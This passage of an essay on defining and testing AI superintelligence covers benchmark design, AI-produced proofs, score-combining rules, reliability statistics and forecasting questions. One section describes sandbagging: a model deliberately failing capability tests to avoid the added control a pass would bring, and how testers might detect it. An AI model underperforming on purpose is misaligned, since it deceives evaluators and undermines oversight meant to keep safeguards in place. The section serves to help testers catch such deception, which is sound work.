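| Claude Opus 5 (single run) | 72.29 | 45.80 | 40.70 | 42.39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (xhigh effort) | 62.75 | 42.96 | 40.86 | 40.74 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro in Claude Code | 41.70 | 18.49 | 16.49 | 16.33 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro in MiMo Code | 27.73 | 11.33 | 11.50 | 14.11 |
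| Average of all 18 configurations | 50.91 | 29.10 | 26.62 | 26.99 |

The average falls by 21.8 points when agents aren't given the procedure, but only another 2.5 when they aren't given the method either. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the agents' main difficulty is turning a method into a complete procedure. But some of the 21.8 points may instead reflect the loss of part of the answer. In the pattern project, the first version includes the equation, which is a large part of what an agent has to work out in the other versions.

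Agents also lost about half the points with full instructions, so ordinary mistakes partly explain a low score without instructions. A tester can allow for this by dividing the score without instructions by the score with full instructions. The result is 52% for the average configuration and 72% for the best one, GPT-5.6 Sol at ultra effort, which by this measure depends much less on instructions.

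The reference results limit what the benchmark can measure. Contributors have to supply a script that produces each result, so people already know how to do every project. A system with a better method can't earn extra credit and might lose points. If a reference result is off by 1% and the scoring program accepts only answers within 0.5% of it, an exact answer is marked wrong. The projects also come from scientific sources that a model may have seen in training.

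Zhou and colleagues don't report scores for human researchers, so nobody can say whether 51.60 is above or below the level of a good scientist. Few scientists could do projects in all 11 fields, and the agents took an average of less than an hour on each. The published results also leave out GPT-6 Astra and every later model. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, so 51.60 probably understates what current systems can do.

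A perfect score on the benchmark would show that a system can reproduce known kinds of research in many fields without instructions, which might well exceed the breadth of any one person. It wouldn't show that the system can discover anything people can't, so the benchmark's name isn't justified yet. Scoring answers against real-world measurements would remove this limit. For the pattern project, a tester could film a real flame or fluid and compare predictions with later frames, so a system with a better equation than the experts' would get a higher score.

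### Collections of unsolved problems

The Open Problems collection in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* (2026) uses mathematics problems that people have tried and failed to solve, so its difficulty isn't limited to what people have already solved. Each problem has its own answer-checking program. Epoch expanded the collection to 50 problems in July 2026 and has corrected it several times. It removed two problems because their programs might have missed correct solutions, and another because a counterexample might be too large for the program to check.

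Epoch also removed the first problem in the collection that an AI had solved. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that the mathematicians Will Brian and Paul Larson published the problem as a conjecture in 2019 and failed several times to solve it. Epoch later decided that the problem had never been notable enough to include. That may be right, but a threshold is unreliable if its author can reject a problem after an AI has solved it.

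Deciding whether people or AI solved a problem is also difficult. In August, Epoch listed an algebra problem as solved by humans, although AI had contributed, because one of the solvers said it would probably be impossible to separate the human reasoning from the machine's. In September, Epoch introduced the label "human + AI" for problems that people probably couldn't have solved without AI but that AI didn't solve alone. A threshold has to specify whether such problems count as solved by AI, because otherwise the number of AI successes could change just because problems were labeled differently.

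Adamczewski and Bloom's collection checks answers with Lean instead of a separate program for each problem, so a system can succeed by either proving or disproving a conjecture. Bloom, who runs a website that lists Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures from problems that were open in August 2026. Each had to be important enough that a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Each of five models had one attempt at every conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%, and the other four solved none.

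According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, the same model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard problems with known answers. The gap between this score and its result on the Erdős test suggests that success on solved problems is a poor guide to success on unsolved ones. But the Erdős test also requires a formal proof, and a model can find a correct argument yet be unable to formalize it in Lean for $300.

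The budget made a clear difference. In further attempts, some with a larger budget, Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures at least once. The original run cost roughly $20,000, and the total with the further attempts was over $220,000. Astra solved one conjecture in all six attempts and two others in only one attempt out of three, so one failure doesn't show that a problem is beyond a system. On 56 of the other conjectures, 172 attempts produced no solutions.

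Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's October release. A later model's training data might include these solutions, so Epoch suggests comparing models only on the remaining conjectures. This keeps the comparison fair, but it makes a fixed pass mark harder to reach, because the easiest conjectures tend to be solved first. A system that solves 10% of the remaining 51 has probably achieved more than a system that solved 10% of the original 68.

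### Three proofs from 2026

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can have five such pairs, if they form two equilateral triangles with a shared side. Erdős conjectured that for large n the maximum number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by showing that some arrangements have more pairs than the conjecture allows.

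The Decoder reported that month that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes that the written proof was 18 pages long, while a later Lean version had 1.2 million lines. The Lean version was longer mainly because it had to prove a deep result that the paper could cite. Epoch describes the model's contribution as autonomous, so people mainly chose the problem and checked the answer.

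The second proof is about two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. For a two-by-two grid with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 13-by-13 grid, each has more than six billion terms when written out. A shortcut computes the determinant in about 1,400 steps, but nobody had found a similar one for the permanent. In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that none exists, a claim known as VP ≠ VNP. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI separately published AI-written proofs that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the grid's size.

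Both proofs have Lean versions, and Anthropic's passed three independent checkers, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* (2026) reports that Anthropic's paper names a Claude research model as its author, and that no human mathematician had checked the proof when the company released it. People still had to check that the formal statement expressed Valiant's conjecture. This is the only one of the three results for which machines did most of the checking as well as the discovery.

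The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, states that the zeta function equals zero only at the negative even numbers and at points whose real part is exactly 1/2. If true, it limits how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from mathematicians' estimates. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof he had found with Claude.

The Lean version of this proof has about 17 million lines. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two tools confirmed that the statement it proves matches the one in Lean's standard library, and separate checkers then validated the proof. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who helped verify it, says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) that mathematicians know the proof is correct but don't know what it is. A threshold based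 on correct results could therefore count the proof now, but one that requires the system to explain its discovery could not count it yet.

People contributed more to this proof than to the other two. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes about six weeks of work in which Alpöge steered the search and Claude developed arguments, some of which Alpöge doesn't yet understand. The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a fast horse. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that a staff member had asked Claude to attempt the hypothesis in August, and that it failed but improved a related result. The later success might be due to Alpöge's guidance, a better model or more time. A tester could find out by giving the same model the problem with several levels of guidance, as ASI-Bench does.

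### What "unsolved" measures

These results are strong evidence of mathematical ability beyond the human level. No model could have memorised the solutions, because nobody had published any. Each system also did something that the whole profession had failed to do, which is a higher standard than beating a sample of experts on a test. OpenAI's October release covers 372 problems across most areas of mathematics, so it is hard to dismiss such successes as luck on a few well-chosen questions.

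But a problem counts as unsolved only because people haven't solved it, so this is another human-comparison criterion. Whether a problem meets it also depends on how hard they tried. Bloom points out that many of the Erdős problems that AI solved were obscure and could be solved with small changes to familiar methods. Even famous problems may have received relatively little work. If the equivalent of 50 mathematicians had worked full-time on the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, that would be about 8,350 years of work, less than 3% of the 300,000 expert-years in the example based on Genewein and colleagues' threshold. A failure by a few dozen people at a time doesn't show that a coordinated group of 30,000 would have failed too.

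One person may even have come close to proving the Riemann hypothesis without AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Alessandro Masullo wrote a 900-page draft proof after almost 12 years of work, and that mathematicians are still checking it. If the draft is correct, a person could solve the problem without AI, and Claude's advantage was speed. Speed can still justify a claim of superintelligence, but the threshold would have to specify how much faster than people a system must be.

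Nobody knows in advance how hard an unsolved problem is. The mathematician Terence Tao recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. A proof in 2026 could mean AI is far more capable than Tao expected, or the problem was easier than it looked. Previous work can also bring a problem closer to a solution than its reputation suggests. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that, according to experts, two of the most exciting results OpenAI published in August used ideas from recent papers without proper credit.

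Successes that a company selects also don't give a success rate. Tao complained that "successes are announced and failures are not". OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that the company had tried other major problems without success before it published ten results in August. OpenAI did give a total for its October release. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that the company's agents solved 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems they were given, or 9%. But OpenAI hasn't said which problems the agents failed to solve, and 9% would be remarkable if all 4,000 were famous but less so if most were obscure.

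Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better mathematical constructions, on 67 problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result for 23 of them, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight. That is an improvement rate of 34% on problems the researchers chose themselves. Gómez-Serrano said that an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months.

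A tester who wants a task-class criterion could choose problems by a rule that ignores whether people have solved them. For example, the tester could list every equation up to a certain length and ask whether each has a solution in whole numbers. The system could support a yes with a solution and a no with a Lean proof, and a computer can check either. The score would be the greatest length at which the system settles at least 95% of the equations. Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no fixed program can settle every such equation, so the test can't run out of hard cases. It would also include some famous problems. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, is equivalent to the claim that a particular, very long equation has no solution.

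Length is only a rough guide to difficulty, though. The equation x³ + y³ + z³ = 29 has the easy solution 3, 1, 1. The equation x³ + y³ + z³ = 33 is just as long, but its first known solution, which Andrew Booker found in 2019, consists of three 16-digit numbers. Most of the equations would also interest no one, so a government or company that wants useful discoveries would still need people to choose the problems.

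## Combining the results into one verdict

A tester who has scored a system on constraint problems, trade-offs and unknown environments still has to turn the three scores into a yes or a no. Suppose system X solves 95% of the constraint problems, 95% of the trade-off problems and 30% of the unknown environments, while system Y solves 72% of each. X's mean score is 73.3% and Y's is 72%, so only X passes if the threshold is a mean of at least 73%, but only Y passes if the threshold is at least 70% in every class.

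### Means, minimums and the rules between them

A mean works well when people can use the abilities separately. For example, a company that wants as much useful work as possible can have X plan its rosters and design its bridges while its engineers handle unfamiliar machinery, so X's weakness there matters little.

A minimum suits jobs that need every ability. Suppose taking over an old chemical plant involves one problem of each kind, and failures are independent. X solves all three with probability 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.30, or 27%, and Y with probability 0.72³, or 37%. A minimum also fits the word "superintelligence" better, because the usual definition covers nearly all cognitive tasks.

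A government that wants a warning of danger may need a different rule. If one ability is enough to cause serious harm, a system should trigger the warning when its highest score reaches the dangerous level. If that level is 0.90, X triggers the warning and Y doesn't. If the harm requires two particular abilities, the government can use the lower of those two scores and ignore the rest.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, treats the mean and the minimum as two ends of one family of rules:

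M = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores. The lower p is, the less a high score can make up for a low one.

| Rule | p | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Geometric mean | 0 (as a limit) | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| Minimum | −∞ (as a limit) | 0.30 | 0.72 |

The choice of mean matters a great deal for real systems. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) divides human cognition into ten equally weighted domains and gives GPT-5, now an old model, 57%. GPT-5 scored 100% in mathematics and 0% in storing long-term memories. Fourati reports an arithmetic mean of 58%, a geometric mean of 16% and a harmonic mean of 0%.

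Even the 16 depends on how Fourati handled a score of zero. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaced it with a tiny positive number. Replacing it with 1% would have produced about 39. Fourati's preferred measure averages the results for every p from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 a score of 24. Fourati points out that 24 is closer than 58 to GPT-5's results on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which were between 10% and 18%. This is weak support for the measure, because percentages on unrelated scales can be close by coincidence.

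Equal weights are also open to dispute. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system that scores 90% on processing speed and zero on long-term memory storage. Equal weights give it the same result as a system that scores 90% on knowledge and zero on speed. Reynolds argues that the two failures aren't equivalent, because a system that can't retain anything new lacks something essential to general intelligence. Anyone who agrees could set a minimum score for each essential ability and average the others.

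All these formulas also assume that a score of 0.70 means about the same in every class. If one test is much harder than another, the author can instead set a separate pass mark for each class and require a system to pass all of them, or a stated number such as 18 out of 20.

### The objection that no scale is neutral

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that any choice of classes and weights is arbitrary. They take intelligence to be the ability to use information to achieve goals in an environment. There are vast numbers of possible goals and environments, and no correct way to divide them into types or decide how much each type counts. One scheme might score a system's intelligence at 3.56, while another that is about equally plausible might give a very different score.

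Their argument applies to both kinds of criterion. People do well in only a small share of possible environments. Almost all their plans fail in the deep sea, and they can't detect electric fields in water. A standard based on people therefore favours what people happen to be good at. But a set of tasks that ignores people is no more neutral, because somebody still has to choose and weight the tasks, just as somebody has to choose the reference machine for the Legg-Hutter score.

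Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. They compare an image classifier that confuses a strawberry with a toy poodle to a person fooled by an optical illusion, and think neither mistake proves a lack of general intelligence. Such mistakes are a problem for the minimum rule, because if a tester keeps adding classes, any system will eventually fail one, and so would people.

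The objection defeats any claim to have measured intelligence itself, but an author who needs a threshold can respond in several ways. One is to publish the whole profile of scores, so that a reader who cares only about constraint problems can see that X is better than Y at them. But a law that imposes a duty on superintelligent systems still needs a rule for turning the profile into a yes-or-no verdict.

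A better response is to restrict the claim to a purpose, which gives a reason for the weights. For a system that will run chemical plants, the weight given to unknown environments can depend on how often operators face equipment they don't understand. Other people can then challenge that weight with evidence about chemical plants. However, this makes the claim narrower. Passing shows that a system is far better than people at running chemical plants, which may not justify the word "superintelligence".

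The author can also check whether the verdict holds under many different weightings. If unknown environments have a weight of w and the other two classes share the rest, X's mean is 0.95 − 0.65w. With equal weights, w is 33.3% and X passes the 0.73 mark, but at 34% it fails. If every possible set of weights is equally likely, X passes 56% of the time, so its verdict depends heavily on which weights the author chooses. Y scores 0.72 whatever the weights are.

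Requiring a system to pass under every possible weighting is the same as requiring its lowest score to pass (the minimum rule), because one possible weighting puts all the weight on its weakest class. An author who wants a milder requirement has to state a range of allowed weights. For example, if each class must have a weight between 20% and 50%, X's weighted mean can fall as low as 0.625.

Only some rankings pass such a check. *LivingArena* (2026) scored models on how well they questioned other models and how well they answered. GPT-5.5 came first under all five weightings of the two scores, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash was second when only answers counted and fifth under the other four. *BenchScope* (2026) varied the weights in a ranking of more than 4,500 models on six tests. Small changes put a different model first 12% of the time, and very large changes 63% of the time. The model that came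 first under equal weights ranked 441st in mathematics.

The choice of tests affected the *BenchScope* ranking more than the weights did. When the researchers removed one test that nearly duplicated another, the leader fell to fourth. The choice of problem classes can also change a result. If a tester splits unknown environments into two classes and X scores 0.30 in both, X's mean falls from 0.733 to 0.625 although its abilities haven't changed. Testers who check the effect of the weights should therefore also try reasonable ways of merging and splitting the classes.

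A tester who tries to avoid weights by ranking the systems within each class and then combining the rankings runs into Arrow's theorem, with the classes as voters. The problem disappears if the systems fit on a single line and each class favours one point on it, as with rosters that differ only in cost. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) looked for this pattern in rankings of language models by three measures, and found it for every subject in 1,426 of 3,486 settings, or 41%. Fixed pass marks avoid the problem because the tester applies them to each system separately.

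A system that scored 0.95, 0.95 and 0.90 would largely avoid the objection, because it would pass under every rule and weighting discussed here. A finer division of the classes might still reveal a weakness. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that people will probably keep some advantages as long as AI systems are built differently from human minds.

### Whether AI abilities rise and fall together

The weights would also matter less if systems that were good at one class of problems were nearly always good at the others. Psychologists have long known that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. They study this pattern with factor analysis, which looks for a small number of hidden quantities that could explain it. The largest of these is often called general intelligence.

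The pattern is even stronger in AI models. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applied a similar method to 19 models and five tests and found that a single quantity accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, compared with the 40–60% typical of people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that the share was 75% for 156 models and ten tests.

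This pattern is partly because newer models are better at almost everything. When Krakauer removed the effect of release date, the 90% fell to 77%. Model size can have a similar effect. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in an older set of results mostly reflected size.

Krakauer also reports that the general factor weakened when reasoning models arrived. On four tests, it accounted for 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024 but 64% among those released from September 2024 onward. The 64% figure comes from four models, and Krakauer describes the results as provisional.

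A larger study, *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026), supports a strong common factor, but not one that explains all the variation that tests share. It analysed twelve tests, four of which imitate paid work or the use of software tools. Among the 96 model configurations with complete results, the main factor explained 74.5% of the shared variation. Removing the effect of release date reduced this to 59.6%, though the sample was too small to be sure of any real reduction.

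Zhu then tried to predict each of the four work-related scores from the other eleven tests. A simple average explained 77% of the variation in those scores, and a model with three factors explained 81%. The three-factor model did better than the average with the prediction methods that fitted best, but worse with those based on decision trees. Zhu's data and the 75% figure come from the same leaderboard, Artificial Analysis, so they are not fully independent.

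A common factor doesn't show that a system's abilities are balanced. Suppose three models score 0.90, 0.92 and 0.94 on constraint problems, and 0.20, 0.22 and 0.24 on unknown environments. The two sets of scores rise together perfectly, so a single factor explains all the variation, yet every model does far worse on unknown environments. Factor analysis rescales the scores on each test before comparing them, which removes the difference in level between tests that a threshold is supposed to detect.

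The three models above show that a jagged profile is statistically compatible with having only one to three underlying capabilities. The ADeLe Team, which develops a different evaluation method, calls it inconsistent to believe both about language models. Its stronger objection is that factor analysis can't find an ability that every model has or every model lacks, because the scores don't vary. GPT-4 and GPT-5, for example, both scored zero on long-term memory storage. A tester therefore can't skip a class of problems just because earlier models' scores in it followed their scores in other classes.

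### Rating problems by what they demand

The team's alternative is to decide in advance which abilities to measure and rate every question by how much of each it requires. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents 18 scales for this, including ones for logical reasoning, understanding other minds and knowledge of natural science. Each runs from 0 to "5 or above", with a description and three example questions for each level. GPT-4o used the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people on a sample.

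The researchers then tested 15 models. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions that make no higher demand on any other scale. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Adding 500 copies of the hardest questions would lower the model's average score below 40%, but its ability would stay at 4.3 because its success rate at each level wouldn't change. A threshold set as a level is therefore harder to manipulate by adding easy or difficult questions than one set as an average score.

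The scales also distinguish hard problems from merely long ones. If a set of ten additions counts as correct only when every sum is right, it is easier to fail than a single addition, but it requires no more mathematics. Zhou and colleagues rate this kind of length on a separate scale.

Comparing a question's demands with a model's abilities helps predict whether the model will succeed. If a question needs level 4 on a scale where the model has an ability of 2, the model will probably fail. Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports that such predictions are about 88% accurate on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. That figure is hard to judge alone, because if a model succeeds at 80% of tasks, always predicting success is right 80% of the time. *ADeLe* also reports a more informative result. Given one question that GPT-4o got right and one that it got wrong, both from unfamiliar tasks, the method rated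 GPT-4o as more likely to succeed on the first about 85% of the time.

This partly answers Chilson and Schwitzgebel. People constructed the 18 scales, but a set that predicts results on new tasks is better than one that doesn't, regardless of which abilities anyone prefers. However, several sets might predict equally well, and predictive accuracy doesn't determine which abilities ought to matter. The method also needs more work before it can define superintelligence. The current scales don't describe levels above 5 in detail, and raters would have to judge the difficulty of problems they can't solve themselves.

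### How many successes are enough

An ability defined by 50% success is far too unreliable for running a hospital. To show at least 99% reliability with 95% confidence, a tester can run 299 independent trials and require the system to succeed in all of them. The chance that a system with 99% reliability succeeds in n trials in a row is 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% when n is 299. The same statistics apply to a machine that beats everyone in a random sample of people.

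The rule often rejects good systems. A system with a true reliability of 99.9% has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. The tester could instead run 473 trials and allow one failure, which gives the same confidence that reliability is at least 99% but lets the 99.9% system pass 92% of the time. The tester must choose between these plans beforehand, because adding trials after a failure makes it easier for a poor system to pass.

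Trials are often less independent than they look. Suppose a tester makes 299 rosters by changing the names and dates in ten basic problems, and a system that can solve one version of a problem can solve every version. The 299 successes then count as only ten, which show a reliability of only about 74%. Repeated testing also makes it more likely that a system passes by chance. If a developer submits ten systems that are each exactly 99% reliable, there is a 40% chance that at least one gets through 299 trials without a failure.

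Chance also affects the combined score. If X's results come from 100 problems per class, the standard error of its mean is about 0.018, more than five times its 0.003 passing margin. Confirming such a narrow pass with 95% confidence would take over 8,000 problems per class. The minimum rule has the same weakness as Chojecki's requirement to pass every family of tasks. If Y's true success rate is 72% in every class and each class has 100 problems, Y has only about a 36% chance of scoring at least 0.70 in all three. With 1,000 problems per class, the chance is about 79%.

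### Budgets, leaked problems and deliberate failure

A large enough budget can make a weakness look like a strength. Suppose the tester lets X try each unknown environment ten times and counts it as solved if any attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, X's score rises from 0.30 to 0.97, and it passes both the mean and the minimum. The tester could detect this by checking the logs for the number of attempts per problem. The tester should also plot the score against spending. If X scores 0.30 at $10 per problem, 0.45 at $100 and 0.60 at $1,000, its score is still rising at the spending limit, so the verdict depends on where the author set that limit.

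All the scores must also come from one system. Leaderboards often list the same model several times with different levels of reasoning effort, so a developer could take the best score in each class from a different version. The harness should stay the same too, because changing the harness can alter a score more than changing the model.

Leaked problems inflate a score because the system may remember the answers. The usual sign is a higher score on old problems than on new ones. If a system solves 90% of 200 published problems and 70% of 200 new ones, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the new problems might be harder. The tester can check this by giving both sets to older models whose training ended before the published set appeared. If those models do equally well on both sets, a leak probably caused the gap.

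Rewording the problems is another way to check for a leak. Kearns cites studies in which paraphrasing a question or changing the names in an arithmetic problem greatly altered models' results. A drop after rewording isn't proof of a leak, though, because it can also mean that the system is fragile. Mistakes in the official answers can provide stronger evidence, since a system that repeatedly gives the same wrong answers as the key has probably seen it.

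Deliberate underperformance has the opposite effect, and it matters most when a pass would bring restrictions. A developer might train a model to fail certain tests, or a model might hold back because it has learned that high scores lead to more control over it. Crude attempts can be detected when they push the score well below chance. A model that guesses on 100 questions with four options each gets about 25 right on average, and has less than a one in 1,000 chance of getting 10 or fewer. A score of 10 therefore suggests that the model can identify many of the right answers and is avoiding them.

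Demand ratings can reveal subtler cases. A model that usually succeeds at level 4 should rarely fail at level 2, so many failures on the easier questions need an explanation. The tester can also check whether the score jumps when the instructions omit the consequences of passing, or after a little extra training on similar problems.

If a model consistently imitated a weaker one by failing only the harder problems, its scores might not reveal the pretense. Failing is therefore weaker evidence than passing, because no system can solve new and difficult problems by pretending. If a threshold is meant to warn of danger, testers should treat a suspicious failure as unresolved and keep the precautions in place until they have explained it.

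### A checklist for judging a claim

The rules for combining results have to be set before the results are known, because the same evidence can support different verdicts. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) considers the claim that AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on psychological testing or learning efficiency. There was too little evidence to decide it under economic definitions. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, so other assessors might score individual definitions differently.

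The same paper recommends asking who wrote a definition, who benefits from it, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can verify it and who may revise the definition. The last question below covers these points. A bad answer to any of the questions below leaves a claim unproven, though the claim may still be true.

1. Did the author publish the purpose, the classes, the pass marks and the rule for combining scores before the test?
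2. Did a single system produce every score, with the same harness and within the stated budget?
3. Has the tester published the score for each class, including the worst?
4. Does the verdict survive reasonable changes to the weights and to the division into classes?
5. Were there enough independent trials to support the claimed reliability, and does the report include every attempt?
6. Does the system do as well on new problems as on published ones of the same difficulty?
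7. If the system failed, did anyone stand to gain from the failure, and did the tester look for signs that it was deliberate?
8. Who wrote the threshold, who certified the result and who can change the rules, and what does each of them stand to gain?

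## Writing the threshold into a forecast, a law or a company policy

People who bet on a forecast have to agree, perhaps years later, on whether the event happened. A company needs to know whether a law applies to a system before it spends a billion dollars training that system. A developer's safety team wants a warning while there is still time to add safeguards. One wording of a threshold rarely suits all these purposes, and some of the most practical thresholds don't mention superintelligence.

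### A forecasting question

Manifold is a website where users bet on future events, mostly with play money. Its question *Will we get ASI before 2031?* defines ASI much as Bostrom did, as AI that surpasses human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest". The answer is yes if somebody has "created and publicly announced" such a system before 2031. In April 2025, users' bets implied a 33% chance of that.

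Two honest judges could easily disagree about this question. The definition starts with "virtually all domains" but ends by requiring a machine "distinctly superior to the best human brains in every field", including emotional intelligence. If a system in 2030 outperformed every scientist, lawyer and general but was worse than a good nurse at comforting the bereaved, one judge could answer yes based on the first phrase and another no based on the second. The condition also doesn't specify whether the developer has to announce the system or announce that it is superintelligent.

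The ambiguity affects the forecaster's odds as well as the judge's verdict. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that a system will surpass people in virtually all fields by 2031, and a 20% chance that one will do so in every field. If the judge is equally likely to choose either reading, the forecaster should bet at 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%, which matches neither estimate.

The exchange Kalshi has a question on AGI, reproduced in Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, that resolves to yes if any company officially announces that it has achieved AGI. Phrases such as "near-AGI" don't count. Judges will rarely disagree about whether a company has made such an announcement, but a company can make one whenever it likes. The listed odds were 64% for an announcement before 2029.

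Manifold has also used a monthly poll that asks users whether weak AGI exists, without defining AGI. A poll always produces an answer, but the answer can change because different people vote. Even a precise question needs somebody to settle unexpected cases. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a staff member with good judgment does this at Kalshi.

Forecasts on Metaculus, another forecasting platform, suggest that people don't use these labels consistently. In October 2026, its users expected the first "weakly general" AI in September 2027 and the first superintelligence about 28 months later, around January 2030. But they didn't expect the first "general" AI, a higher standard than weakly general, until November 2030. It is odd to expect superintelligence ten months before general AI, although different people answered each question and adding medians gives only a rough date.

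### The same question with a test in it

The model threshold for constraint problems could replace Manifold's definition:

> Before 1 January 2031, will a tester with no financial interest in the result report that one AI system solved at least 95 of 100 new constraint problems in at least 18 of 20 secret families? The system may use 24 hours and $1,000 of computing per problem. Each problem must be large enough that the best of three named solvers would need about 1,000 times that budget.

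A judge can now settle the question by reading the tester's report. Forecasters can study the evidence in advance, for example by plotting the size of the largest problem each new model solves.

A forecast that a system will pass a test also depends on somebody running the test. If there is a 40% chance that a system capable of passing will exist by 2031, but only a 25% chance that anyone would test it, the chance of a yes answer is 10%. The forecasting question's author could cancel all bets if nobody runs the test. But testers may wait until a system looks likely to pass, so the forecast would then cover only the cases in which somebody thought the test worth running. Paying for the test in advance and fixing its date would solve both problems.

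The larger loss is that the question is no longer about superintelligence. A narrow system with an excellent solver could pass, and adding other classes of problems would require a rule for combining the results. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* asks whether the system that satisfies Metaculus's list of tasks will be general enough for the question's author to call it AGI. The market gave a 76% chance that it won't be. Only seven people had traded, so this is weak evidence, but it illustrates the risk that a system could complete a list of tasks without fitting the concept the list replaced.

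Lists can also have loopholes. One condition in Metaculus's question on weakly general AI requires a system to explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play. Critics noticed that a developer could first train the system on very similar games, which would defeat the purpose of the limit. Another condition, quoted in published notes by the software designer Andy Matuschak, requires a single unified system, not a set of specialised parts. That excludes a chess program joined to an exam program, but it is less clear whether it excludes a language model that calls a separate solver, as many current systems can.

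### Milestones in place of labels

The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra argued in early 2026 that forecasters should give up broad labels and describe the event that worries them. Phrases like "virtually all" mean very different things to different readers, and few people picture anything from them. Cotra proposes the term "self-sufficient AI population" for AI systems and machinery that could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Robots would have to maintain the power stations, mine quartz, make chips and build new data centres, and the AIs would have to invent replacements for anything that ran out.

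Cotra chose this milestone because it relates to the danger of AI killing everyone. An AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would destroy itself too. The milestone also reveals disagreements that the term "AGI" hides. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years, and expects many people who believe AGI already exists would find this absurd.

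The milestone depends on how widely people deploy AI, as well as on what AI can do. A model might be able to run every power station in a country whose citizens don't allow it to. Cotra considers this dependence an advantage, because companies in the AI industry will probably automate their work soon after they can, and anyone who doubts this disagrees substantially about the future. But the milestone is hard to judge, because nobody can remove all the humans to see what happens. Cotra expects a period when a few people still work in the supply chain and nobody knows whether the machines need them. It might be easier to settle whether a data centre and its power plant have run for a year without anyone entering either.

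Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. The vagueness did little harm when AI was far from meeting any definition of AGI. AI's abilities are now so uneven that a system can meet one definition years before another, so serious people can disagree about whether AGI has arrived or is a decade away. Toner recommends naming the change one expects and the ability that would cause it. Someone worried about an intelligence explosion could ask about fully automated AI research, while someone worried about permanent job losses could ask about AI that adapts as well as people do.

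Concrete milestones can still be ambiguous. *hurtling through 2026*, a review of one forecaster's predictions for the year, describes a forecast that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal. After AI proved dozens of theorems, the forecaster judged this prediction wrong, then became less sure. An AI may produce a proof good enough for a journal months before any editor accepts it, so anyone writing such a forecast has to specify whether the proof or its publication counts.

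### What the Senate bill defines

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, defines artificial superintelligence. An AI qualifies if it has all of the characteristics below, or if somebody could easily modify it to have them.

| Characteristic | Kind of criterion | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
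| Works autonomously and effectively for long periods in open-ended environments, with broad objectives | Behaviour | How long, and how often it must succeed |
| Matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks | Human comparison | Which people, which domains, and how to count them |
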